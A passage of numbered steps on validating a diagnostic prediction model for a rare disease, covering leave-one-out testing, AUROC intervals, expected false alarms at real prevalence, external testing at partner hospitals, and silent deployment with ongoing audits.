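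3. **Test on each real case in turn.** The team leaves out one case and 500 controls, trains on the rest and records what share of the 500 score below the case that was left out. It does this 18 times, and the average share is the AUROC. No model scores a patient it has trained on, and every case serves for both training and testing. If the average is 0.80, the formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.68 to 0.92, which the team should report with the score. It should also run the simple models on the same splits. If the complex model is not clearly better, the simple one is the safer choice.

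4. **Estimate the workload at the real prevalence.** The team counts false alarms among the thousands of controls and calculates the PPV for the clinics in the plan. If the model finds 14 of the 18 cases, its detection rate is 78%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 52% to 94%. The plan should still make sense at 52%.

5. **Ask other hospitals to test the finished model.** The team sends out the model with its settings and threshold fixed, and each partner runs it on its own patients and returns the results without sharing records. Five hospitals with 18 cases each would reduce the standard error at an AUROC of 0.80 from 0.063 to about 0.03. The partners should report their results separately as well as together, because a good average can hide one hospital where the model fails.

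6. **Run it silently, then keep checking.** For several months the model scores new patients without showing the results to their doctors. A disease this rare may produce only one or two new cases in that time, too few to measure accuracy, but the run will reveal missing inputs, unexpected numbers of alerts and scores that arrive too late to help. Once the model is in use, the specialist should also read a small random sample of files that it did not flag. The team should add each new diagnosis to a list that records whether the model had found it, and repeat the tests whenever the hospital changes its record system or its laboratory routines.
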